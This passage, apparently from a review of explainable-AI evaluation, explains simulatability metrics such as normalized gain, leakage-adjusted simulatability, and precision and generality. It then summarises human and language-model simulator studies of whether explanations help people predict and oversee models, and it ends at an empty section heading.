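The measured gain also depends on what the simulator sees in the baseline condition. Mayne and colleagues show it the original question, the target model's answer and the changed question, then add only the explanation in the test condition, as do Hong and Roth (2026) in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. As a check, Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline with only the changed question. The smallest model in one family had scored poorly in the main test but had the highest gain in its family over this second baseline. It nearly always gave the same answer, so seeing one answer already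 helped the simulator a lot. A gain over the second baseline therefore includes the effect of seeing the answer as well as the effect of the explanation.

Both measures describe the explanations, and they can fall even as a model becomes more simulatable. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that after training brought a model's behavior into line with its own stated rules, simulators who had not seen the rules predicted it with 78.5% accuracy, up from 73%. If accuracy with the rules had been 80% both before and after training, the NSG would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.07, although the model had become easier to predict without the rules and no harder to predict with them. Anyone interested in the model as well as its explanations should therefore look at A₀ and A₁ separately.

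### When the explanation gives the answer away

Researchers can't always separate the explained items from the tested ones. When they want to know whether a written rationale accounts for the particular output it accompanies, the rationale may reveal that output, a problem called label leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model was asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. The model chose "exhaustion" and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". The simulator can pick the right option from the word "exhausted".

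Hase and colleagues detect leakage by showing the simulator the explanation without the input. If the simulator still predicts the output correctly, they count the explanation as leaking. They want to keep leakage from dominating the score, but they don't regard it as a fault in itself, since by this test about 85% of human-written explanations leak in one of their datasets and about 97% in the other.

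For item i, let cᵢ(x, e) be 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the input x and the explanation e, and 0 if it doesn't. Let cᵢ(x) be the same for the input alone and cᵢ(e) for the explanation alone. There are n₁ leaking items, for which cᵢ(e) = 1, and n₀ non-leaking items, for which cᵢ(e) = 0. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ [cᵢ(x, e) − cᵢ(x)], summed over the non-leaking items

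LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ [cᵢ(x, e) − cᵢ(x)], summed over the leaking items

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

The measure is the average of the two groups' gains, with the groups weighted equally whatever their size.

In a version of the bank example where half of the explanations leak, the simulator goes from 35 right out of 50 to 45 in the leaking half, a gain of 20 percentage points. In the other half it gets 35 right both times. The LAS is 10 points, the same as the plain gain, because the LAS gives the two groups equal weight and here they are equally large. The adjustment matters when leaking explanations are much more common or much rarer than this. The following table shows the effect with the baseline held at 70%, the gain in the leaking group at 20 points and the gain in the non-leaking group at zero.

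| Explanations that leak | Accuracy with explanations | Gain | NSG | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 2 points | 0.07 | 10 points |
| 50% | 80% | 10 points | 0.33 | 10 points |
| 90% | 88% | 18 points | 0.60 | 10 points |

The plain gain and the NSG rise with the share of explanations that leak, while the LAS stays the same, so a model can't improve its LAS merely by leaking more often. But the LAS is still 10 points in all three rows, even though the whole improvement comes from leaking explanations. Only LAS₀, which is zero, shows that explanations that didn't leak the answer didn't help. The two parts are more informative than their average, so a study that uses the LAS should report both.

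*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that very frequent leakage can make the equal averaging unreliable. If 970 of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half the score, so a single prediction among them moves it by more than one and a half points. The leakage test also mislabels some explanations. Hase and colleagues used tasks with three possible answers, but if the only outputs are "approve" and "refuse", a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess right about half the time, and those explanations will count as leaking. *RORA* (2024) argues that LAS and similar scores remain vulnerable to explanations that restate or paraphrase the answer. It proposes finding the words that may leak the answer and training the simulator on edited examples until it stops relying on them.

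### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoids most leakage by having people predict the model's answers to new questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a person would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they can't, the explanation has misled the person, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

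In their test, a language model reads the explanation and writes a set C of related questions. A simulator then decides what the explanation implies about each question x′. Call this inference h(x′). If the explanation implies nothing either way, the question is "unsimulatable" and drops out, which leaves a smaller set C*. With o(x′) for the target model's actual answer and |C*| for the number of questions left,

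precision = (number of questions in C* with h(x′) = o(x′)) / |C*|

Deciding which questions to drop can be difficult. In one explanation, a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others objected that it doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to judge whether the explanation logically implies an answer, filling any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. This rule can be unfair to the model. If the explanation is "omnivores can use chopsticks" and the model wrongly believes that pigs aren't omnivores, it will answer that pigs can't use chopsticks. That answer is consistent with the explanation but counts against the model.

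Now suppose the 100 loan applications are changed versions of others whose decisions the model has explained. The explanations imply a decision for 60 of them, and 54 of these inferences are right. The simulator guesses on the other 40 and gets 26 right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, as before, but the precision is 54/60, or 90%. Chen and colleagues didn't include a baseline, so the precision would still be 90% even if the simulator could have predicted all 54 decisions without any explanation.

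Dropping questions also gives up Hase and Bansal's fourth control, and the numbers involved are large. In the yes-or-no part of the study, only 53 to 59% of the questions written by GPT models were simulatable. The second measure, generality, partly makes up for this. It is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C*:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

Here x′ and x″ are two different questions in C*, and α measures their similarity. One version of α is the number of words the two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is one third. If every pair in C* has this similarity, the generality is two thirds.

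Generality measures the variety of questions an explanation covers, not the number. An explanation that only covers near-copies of the original question will have low generality, however precise it is. An explanation that covers two very different questions out of ten can score higher than one that covers nine similar ones.

### Free text

All of these scores depend on deciding whether a prediction is correct, which is easy when the output is "approve" or "refuse". For short answers, Hong and Roth use two standard measures. Exact match gives credit only if the predicted answer is the same as the model's, apart from trivial differences in form. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the simulator predicts "1263" and the model answers "in 1263", all the predicted words are in the answer, but only half of the answer's words are in the prediction. F1 combines the two shares as 2 × 1 × ½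 / (1 + ½), which is two thirds.

Neither measure works for a summary of a news article, because a model could write many acceptable summaries and nobody could predict the exact wording. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the simulator predict a set of possible outputs. For example, if a model explains that its summaries include the key event, a person can expect its summary of an article on the opening of the 2024 Olympics to mention the opening ceremony. The predicted set is then every summary that mentions the ceremony, and the prediction is correct if the actual output is in that set.

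Since nobody can list every member of such a set, Limpijankit and colleagues break the explanation into "atomic units", the separate pieces of information in it. A new article is simulatable if every unit applies to it. Precision is then

precision = (units of the explanation that appear in the model's output) / (all units of the explanation)

Suppose the explanation is that a summary should give the key event, its date, a quotation and the likely consequences. A new article contains all four, so it is simulatable. If the model's summary leaves out the quotation, the precision is 3/4. Under the original definition, the summary would fail completely because it isn't in the set of texts with all four elements. The practical version gives partial credit and ignores anything else in the summary.

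The method needs adjusting when an explanation links information in the question to information in the answer. In the study's medical task, a model might say it recommends seeing an allergist because the patient has had a runny nose for three months. The symptoms should appear in the new patient's question and the recommendation in the new answer, so the researchers sort the explanation's units into patient details, which determine whether the case is simulatable, and suggestions, which determine precision. GPT-4 Turbo did the sorting, and human annotators accepted its breakdown of only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% of the news explanations. A low precision score in medicine may therefore partly reflect sorting errors.

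Like Chen and colleagues' version, this one has no baseline. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so an explanation containing this prediction will score well but add little to what people already expected. Mayne and colleagues, whose measure has a baseline, say that extending it to free text is still an open problem.

One way around the difficulty is to ask a yes-or-no question about the text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask whether a specific edit to the prompt would change how often a model shows a specific behavior. In one case, a model explaining a piece of code misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The simulator sees the original exchange and a claim that the edit makes a difference, then estimates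 the probability that the claim is true. The researchers count a claim as true if the edit moved the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved it by at most 15, and they exclude cases in between. A simulator that gets no explanation can serve as a baseline for one that does. But the claim names the edit and the behavior, so the simulator never has to work out what the model might write.

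## Do explanations help people predict a model?

Explanations have helped people predict a model's outputs in some experiments and made no detectable difference in many others. They helped most clearly when the model was small enough for people to read in full, or when the explanation named something people could look for in the next input.

### Reading the whole model

A rule list or formula can serve as its own explanation if it is simple enough to follow. Lage and colleagues compared three kinds of complexity in six online experiments that tested people on rules about aliens. They recruited 900 people but analyzed answers from only 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. The findings therefore apply to people who can already handle formal rules.

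Extra concepts slowed people down the most. Suppose the bank approves "settled" applicants, meaning those who own a home or have held the same job for five years. Each such concept added about six seconds, so a rule set with five took over 20 seconds longer than a rule set with one. Going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds. Repeating a condition in more rules added a few seconds at most, and that difference could have been due to chance. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out the concept than when it used a name defined elsewhere, which Lage and colleagues had not expected.

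None of this significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. A test that measures only accuracy can therefore miss much of the effort a model requires.

The kind of calculation matters too. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, analyzed 334 responses to an online quiz. One question gave the formula

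(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

and asked roughly what it comes to when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. (The answer is −41.) Other questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds. The researchers combined the share of correct answers with people's confidence into a percentage score, and then fitted an equation that estimates the score from features of the formula. By that equation, adding a constant to a formula costs 0.9 points, taking its cosine costs 4.1, and taking the cosine of something that is already a sine costs 8.6. The equation explains only about half of the variation in the scores, so the exact numbers mean little, but sheer length mattered much less than functions inside functions.

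The largest study of this kind is by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people for four experiments and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. For some people the model used two features, and for others it used eight. Some saw the weights, and others saw only the estimates. The two-feature model was

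price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so an apartment of 788 square feet with one bathroom comes to $878,000. The researchers built the eight-feature model to give the same rounded estimates on nearly all the apartments they used, which means that differences between the groups came from how the model looked and not from what it predicted.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed the model's estimate for each new apartment before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature formula came closest (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments). Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, showed the same pattern.

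These participants could see the formula while they guessed, so they could calculate the model's output instead of inferring it. Even so, a complete and accurate explanation made the model harder to predict when the explanation contained eight terms. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and they suspect that the extra detail overwhelmed people.

### Explaining a model that is too large to read

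People have to learn about a large neural network from partial explanations. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, who gave 2,166 responses in 39 tests. Besides LIME and Anchor, they used prototypes, which show the most similar case the model has stored, and a "decision boundary" method, which edits the input step by step until the output flips. The fifth kind was a composite of the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals after the ± sign. The first two columns of results divide the responses by subject matter, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

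| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | 11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | 9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

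Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero. LIME helped people predict the income model, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. Even these results are weak evidence, because if no explanation had any effect, one comparison in 20 would still be expected to pass the 5% threshold that Hase and Bansal used, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. But the intervals are so wide that an explanation could have raised accuracy by five points without the study detecting it, so Hase and Bansal advise caution.

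An explanation can also mislead, as in the review of "a bittersweet film", for which Anchor's rule gave no guidance. The edit replaced three words and flipped the model's output from positive to negative. LIME's explanation of the original output included all three words but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. Anyone relying on those weights would expect the output to stay positive. After seeing explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change.

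Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with pictures. They say we understand a model's rules if we can use the rules we inferred to predict its output correctly, which is close to the sufficiency claim. To avoid the practice effects that Hase and Bansal's design allowed, they put each person in only one condition, with about 30 people in each. They recruited 1,150 people and kept about 720 after screening.

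The explanations were heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this three times. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, in case any colorful picture made people pay more attention.

One model, meant to tell huskies from wolves, relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last of three rounds, people who had studied the images without heatmaps correctly predicted 62.9% of its outputs, while people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84.1%. Over all three rounds, three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation. Three methods also helped with a model that sorted leaves into two plant families, though the gains were smaller, and only one method,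 SmoothGrad, helped on both tasks. No method helped on a third task, telling kit foxes from red foxes.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. If the heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, the rule is easy to guess. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model uses their shape, size or color. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. With only three tasks, this evidence is suggestive at best, but the hypothesis would also explain the failure with the bittersweet film, where a list of words and weights did not tell people what would happen when the words changed.

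They also checked a popular way of grading heatmaps without people, which is to remove the pixels a heatmap marks as important and measure how far the model's score drops. Methods that did well on this measure of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and some were among the least useful on the two tasks where heatmaps helped.

The most substantial recent result is from *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026). The team modified the neural network that plans a car's route so that its decisions pass through concepts such as "Close to cyclist", and displayed each concept's probability to the driver. On a test track, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. But the display showed a high probability for "Approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle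 was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

Nine of the company's drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public then watched recordings of three such events. Before and after seeing the concepts, they chose between two possible reasons for the car's behavior and predicted what it would do if something in the scene were different. Beliefs about the reason improved for 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others, and people whose beliefs improved more also tended to improve more in their predictions. This is unusually direct support for the evidence claim, because Kenny and colleagues measured beliefs and predictions separately. But someone who reads "Approaching stopped vehicle" can work out both answers from that display, that the cone isn't the reason and that removing it won't help, without understanding much else about the car. The study also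 had no comparison group.

In a further experiment with a control group, 51 people saw the concepts alongside videos from public roads in Las Vegas, and 48 saw only the car's speed and steering. When the car did something surprising, the group that saw the concepts was better at predicting what it would do under changed conditions, by about 0.6 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.0). In ordinary situations the concepts made no significant difference. People can often predict ordinary driving by asking what a sensible driver would do, so an explanation helps little unless the car does something else. One weakness is that, for safety, a human drove in these videos while the modified planner ran in the background, and the researchers picked moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's.

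Other recent studies have looser designs. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified short texts themselves, then predicted a model's output for the same texts while viewing an explanation. The researchers had chosen texts on which the models were right 80 to 90% of the time, so participants could have predicted most outputs just by classifying the texts correctly. The explanation also showed how much each concept contributed to the model's choice of class. Researchers have also begun to test whether language models' explanations of themselves help people predict them, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*.

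### Can people tell when an explanation has helped?

Asking people whether an explanation was good is much easier than testing them on it. Hase and Bansal had participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did", and then predict the output for the edited input. They found no clear link between higher ratings and more correct predictions. For movie reviews, the estimated change in accuracy when an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4 was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income records was almost the same. Both ranges include zero, but a gain of five points per step would be large over the whole scale, so the study doesn't rule out a real connection.

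Better evidence comes from Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed 183 people pictures of 24 meals and asked them to predict an AI's decisions about the fat content. The AI was a simulation that the researchers had set to be wrong a quarter of the time. The explanation was four pictures of meals that the AI had classed as similar for half of the meals, and a list of the ingredients it had recognized for the other half. Participants correctly predicted 64% of the decisions with either kind of explanation, although 62% of them said they would rather work with the AI that showed similar meals, and 58% trusted it more.

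People have some sense of how hard a task was and whether they got it right. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people generally took longer on the rule sets they called difficult. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, people who used explanations based on parts of a bird rated their confidence at 2.95 out of 4 on average when their answer was correct and 2.32 when it was wrong. Judging an explanation is harder because people would also have to know how well they would have done without it, which they never experience.

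### Better predictions, worse decisions

People usually want to predict a model for a practical reason, such as knowing when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people would overrule a model by including an apartment that their models badly overpriced. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, the estimate came to about $1.5 million. Participants guessed the model's estimate, saw it, and then gave their own. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who could not (p = 0.003). On ordinary apartments, where following the model would have been wise, people who saw the two-feature model's formula followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's estimates followed those.

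The people who saw no formula may have benefited from misunderstanding the model. They apparently assumed that it would take the odd layout into account, so they predicted a lower estimate than it gave, which may have pulled their own valuations toward a sensible price. People who knew the two-feature formula correctly expected a high estimate, which may have pulled their valuations up.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own price for every apartment before hearing about the model. This time, seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people valued apartments without first guessing the model's estimate. Those who saw the formula were again worse at correcting mistakes, so the influence of an earlier guess can't fully explain the effect. But the difference disappeared when a message warned that an apartment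 had an unusual layout. This suggests that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, and that a simple warning is enough to undo the harm.

Buçinca and colleagues argue more generally against prediction tests, which they call "proxy tasks" because the tests stand in for the decisions that people actually have to make. In a second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content of the same meals themselves, and 65 of them were given the AI's recommendations and both kinds of explanation. When the recommendation was wrong, these 65 gave the right answer 63% of the time if the explanation showed similar meals and 48% of the time if it listed ingredients (p = 0.01). The prediction test had shown no difference between the two kinds of explanation. Preferences also reversed, with 63% now favoring the ingredient lists.

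Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to attention. Someone predicting an AI's decision must study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. When 11 other people thought aloud while making decisions, most preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction test, perhaps because talking made them examine the explanations. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* summarizes earlier research as finding that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people check whether the AI is right. In Buçinca's study, for example, the AI mistook a picture of churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four "similar" meals made the mistake easy to spot.

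But noticing that churros aren't fries takes knowledge of food and hardly any knowledge of how the AI works in general. Besides understanding the model, good decisions also depend on things like knowing the subject and paying attention. A loan officer may know exactly which applicants the bank's model will refuse but not which of them would have repaid. If she then makes poor lending decisions, that doesn't show that she misunderstands the model, and a test of her understanding need not predict how well she lends. Buçinca and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that prediction tests evaluate a person's mental model of the system while that person is paying attention to it.

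This reply preserves prediction as a test of understanding, but anyone who makes it has to test separately whether a more simulatable model leads to safer decisions. The reply is also less convincing to someone who, like Páez, regards understanding as success in using what one knows. The people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's estimates but were slower to object when it valued a one-bedroom apartment at $1.5 million, so in Speith and colleagues' terms they were good at predicting the model but poor at assessing it.

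## Can a language model replace the person in the test?

Most of the experiments with people were too small to detect modest effects, largely because people's time is expensive. For *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), ten people spent 40 hours each making predictions on 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes a prompt. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the simulator and ran 24,560 variants of its experiment for about seven dollars.

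Using a language model in place of people makes it practical to compare many kinds of explanation and rerun the test whenever one changes. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that a program can also learn from thousands of examples, while Hase and Bansal's students had a few dozen at most. They add that people's preconceptions may interfere when they try to predict a model. Language models also have preconceptions that interfere with their predictions.

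### Training a student

Pruthi and colleagues call the target model the teacher and the simulator the student. They train one student on the teacher's outputs alone and another on the outputs plus explanations, then test both on new inputs without explanations. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states the assumption behind such tests, that good explanations help a student simulate its teacher better than bad explanations or none do.

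The main teacher was a neural network that labeled film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation marked the 10% of words that an attribution method rated most important. To make a student use the marks, the researchers either penalized it during training for attending to other words or had it predict the marked words as well as the label. In the experiments with the penalty and 1,000 training reviews, a student without explanations matched the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. LIME's marks left this almost unchanged at 91.3%, while marks based on the teacher's own attention, the numbers that set how much each word influences the others, raised it to 93.9%.

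Students never see explanations of the test inputs, so a method can't do well just by encoding the teacher's output in its explanations. For example, a method could mark the first 10% of the words when the output is positive and the next 10% when it is negative. Anyone who saw the marks could tell what the output was without learning anything about the teacher. In this test, a student trained on such marks matched the teacher only 82.8% of the time.

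Pruthi and colleagues then tried a similar test on 30 people, who read 40 reviews with marked words and predicted the teacher's output for 20 other reviews. Those who had seen attention-based marks got 69% right, those who had seen LIME's got 68%, and those who had seen randomly chosen words marked got 75%. With about ten people in each group, none of the differences was significant. The explanations that helped the programs most may not help people, or the study may have been too small to detect a benefit.

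### Prompting a language model

A language model can read the same written explanations as a person and needs no special training for the test. In ALMANACS, the simulator was GPT-4 and the questions covered 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Mills and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions without an objective answer so that the simulator couldn't predict the model's answers by solving the questions itself. They explain that if the questions were about calculus, an explanation method that produced calculus lessons could help the simulator predict a competent model's answers without containing any information about that model.

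GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the target model's probability of answering yes to each, and had to estimate the probability for a new question. Some new questions contained phrases that appeared in none of the examples, so copying the nearest example would often fail. If y is the target model's probability of yes and ŷ is the estimate, the error is

KL = y log(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))

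which is zero for a perfect estimate. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 60% when the true figure is 80% gives an error of 0.09.

For one target model, the average error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with each of four kinds of explanation, including the model's own written rationales. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. To check whether GPT-4 could use an explanation at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula whose workings they knew. The error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when they told GPT-4 roughly which phrases mattered, and to 0.16 when they gave it the formula's weights. GPT-4 could therefore use good information, which suggests the four kinds of explanation added little to what the ten examples already showed.

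ConSim tested concept-based explanations on tasks such as working out someone's profession from a short biography. Poché and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini examples of the target model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind them, and had it predict the target model's outputs on new texts. The concepts made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the biographies itself without using the concepts, so they replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the names hidden, the explanations clearly helped. When two other language models made the predictions, the methods for extracting concepts ranked in much the same order as with GPT-4o-mini, though the researchers acknowledged that they had "no actual proof" that the same would be true with people.

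### Answering for oneself

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and colleagues tested ConSim again with new target models, more datasets and a different simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. The ranking was broadly the same, and three ways of extracting concepts ranked above no explanation while two others ranked near the bottom. They then added feature attributions and written rationales, and repeated the main comparisons with three more simulators.

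Explanations had little effect when the simulators could see the real class names. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Attributions produced a significant gain for only one simulator, and rationales for none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse on average with every kind of explanation.

The most revealing prompt contained only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the target model's outputs and no explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the target model was wrong on half of the inputs, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators with this prompt scored above 70%. Even if they matched every one of the target model's correct outputs, they must also have matched at least 40% of its errors, since

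½ × 100% + ½ × 40% = 70%

They can't have learned about these errors from the prompt. More likely, the same texts mislead both the simulator and the target model. If a surgeon's biography reads like a physician's, both may answer "physician". This is a broader form of the task-solving shortcut, in which the simulator gives its own answer, right or wrong, and that answer often matches the target model's. Hase and Potts's rule of keeping only questions on which the two disagree would prevent this, but balancing right and wrong outputs doesn't.

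On IMDB film reviews, the simulators took the usual shortcut and nearly always gave the correct label. As a result, they matched the target model only 45 to 53% of the time, which is about chance.

Poché and colleagues found other signs that the simulators were answering for themselves:

- Any two prompts led to the same prediction in 77 to 90% of cases, even when one contained explanations and the other only the class names.
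- For a group of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method's main clue was that words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" counted against it. Simulators scored 71.2% with either.
- Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its score. This is bad news for researchers who rely on such an instruction to block the shortcut.
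- Explanations helped most when the simulator had to choose between similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where its own judgment was a poorer guide.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that the gains could be small because the explanations contained little information, not because the simulators ignored them. They think a flaw in the test is more likely, since the pattern recurred across three kinds of explanation and three simulators. But ALMANACS also found almost no gain, and its questions had no correct answers for simulators to rely on instead of the explanations, so weak explanations remain a serious possibility.

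### Cracking the code

Hiding the class names removes the shortcut only if the simulator can't infer what the classes are. Poché and colleagues showed how easily an explanation can reveal the classes, using a baseline in which the only "concept" given for each class is its real name. In the bank example, this would mean telling the simulator that Class_1 goes with "refuse", which doesn't explain how the model decides whom to refuse. But the simulator can then judge each applicant itself and translate its answer into the matching label.

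When the class names were hidden, the empty baseline beat every real method. It scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher than the best of them and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the real names were visible, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points.

Neither the leakage-adjusted score nor withholding explanations at test time guards against this label leakage. The explanations accompany only the examples, but they reveal the meaning of every label the simulator must predict. Banning class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent this either, because "operates on patients" identifies a surgeon just as well. Some of the gain that ConSim found after hiding the names may therefore have come from the simulator working out what the labels meant.

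Poché and colleagues recommend including many inputs that the target model gets wrong, and choosing tasks new or difficult enough that the simulator can't rely on what it already knows. They also want every study to include a leakage baseline like theirs. Because Llama-3.1-8B behaved so differently from the rest, they advise using several simulators, preferring the more capable ones, and reporting results for each. They recommend repeating the test often enough to get stable estimates, and reporting effect sizes as well as significance. Their own simulators were small by current standards, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

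### Do programs predict as people do?

In their 2023 study of precision, Chen and colleagues checked whether language models draw the same conclusions from an explanation as people do. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two people agree 75% of the time and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.5. The table shows the results for yes-or-no questions of fact and for a task in which the target model chooses the better of two replies to a post.

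| Who is compared | Questions of fact | Choosing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, though agreement among people was low on the second task. Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4 as the simulator for that task and kept people for the first. Both language models are now old, and their successors may do better. But in June 2026, Hong and Roth still considered it an open question how closely a language model's predictions match human thinking. The kappas show that GPT-4 and people read an explanation in similar ways, but not that they are equally good at learning a model's behavior from examples, which is also part of what a simulator does.

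ALMANACS offers a more direct comparison, because its ten human participants saw the same examples and explanations as GPT-4. Across all topics, no explanation reliably helped either the people or GPT-4. On hiring decisions, however, written rationales and lists of important words helped people but made no difference to GPT-4. GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost every topic, and Mills and colleagues suspect that it is better at picking up patterns from examples. If so, an explanation that points out a pattern in the examples would not help GPT-4, but could help a person who had missed the pattern.

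*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), by Chen, Johnson and colleagues (a different Chen), reports the opposite mismatch. They trained a program on the information that participants in a planned study would receive, to find out which explanations are worth testing on people. In one experiment, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and had to say whether the model would predict a higher price if the piece were longer. Some also saw an importance score for each measurement. With scores from LIME, the program answered 99.7% of the questions correctly and people 69.4%. With two other kinds of score or none at all, the program got between 60 and 65%, while people got between 41 and 49%, which is no better than guessing.

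LIME's scores are so useful here because they are the weights in its weighted sum, so a positive score for length suggests that a longer piece would cost more. A positive score from SHAP, another attribution method, means only that the length contributed to a high price, and the price might still fall if the length increased. In a pilot study, several people misread the researchers' definition of the scores and assumed that a positive score meant the price would rise. People also struggled with three or more measurements in the pilots, so the final study used two.

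The same explanation was still best for both the program and the people, and this was also true when the task was to detect a fault in a model's training data. In a third comparison, LIME was again the most useful. On income records, the program reached 100% accuracy with it, and Hase and Bansal's students reached 81.9%. But the program had an advantage because it was given an explanation of each item it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately withheld from people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues conclude that large differences between explanations tend to carry over from programs to people, and warn that small ones may not.

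Different kinds of program may also disagree. Hong and Roth tested explanations of how language models answer questions about a passage, using both a prompted language model and trained student models. When the explanation named the sentence that had most influenced the target model, the prompted simulator's exact-match accuracy rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. The student models' gains from such explanations showed little or no relation to the prompted simulator's, and the two tests agreed well only on step-by-step reasoning. Each comparison used only three target models and two closely related scores, so the disagreement may not be real.

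### From the program to the person

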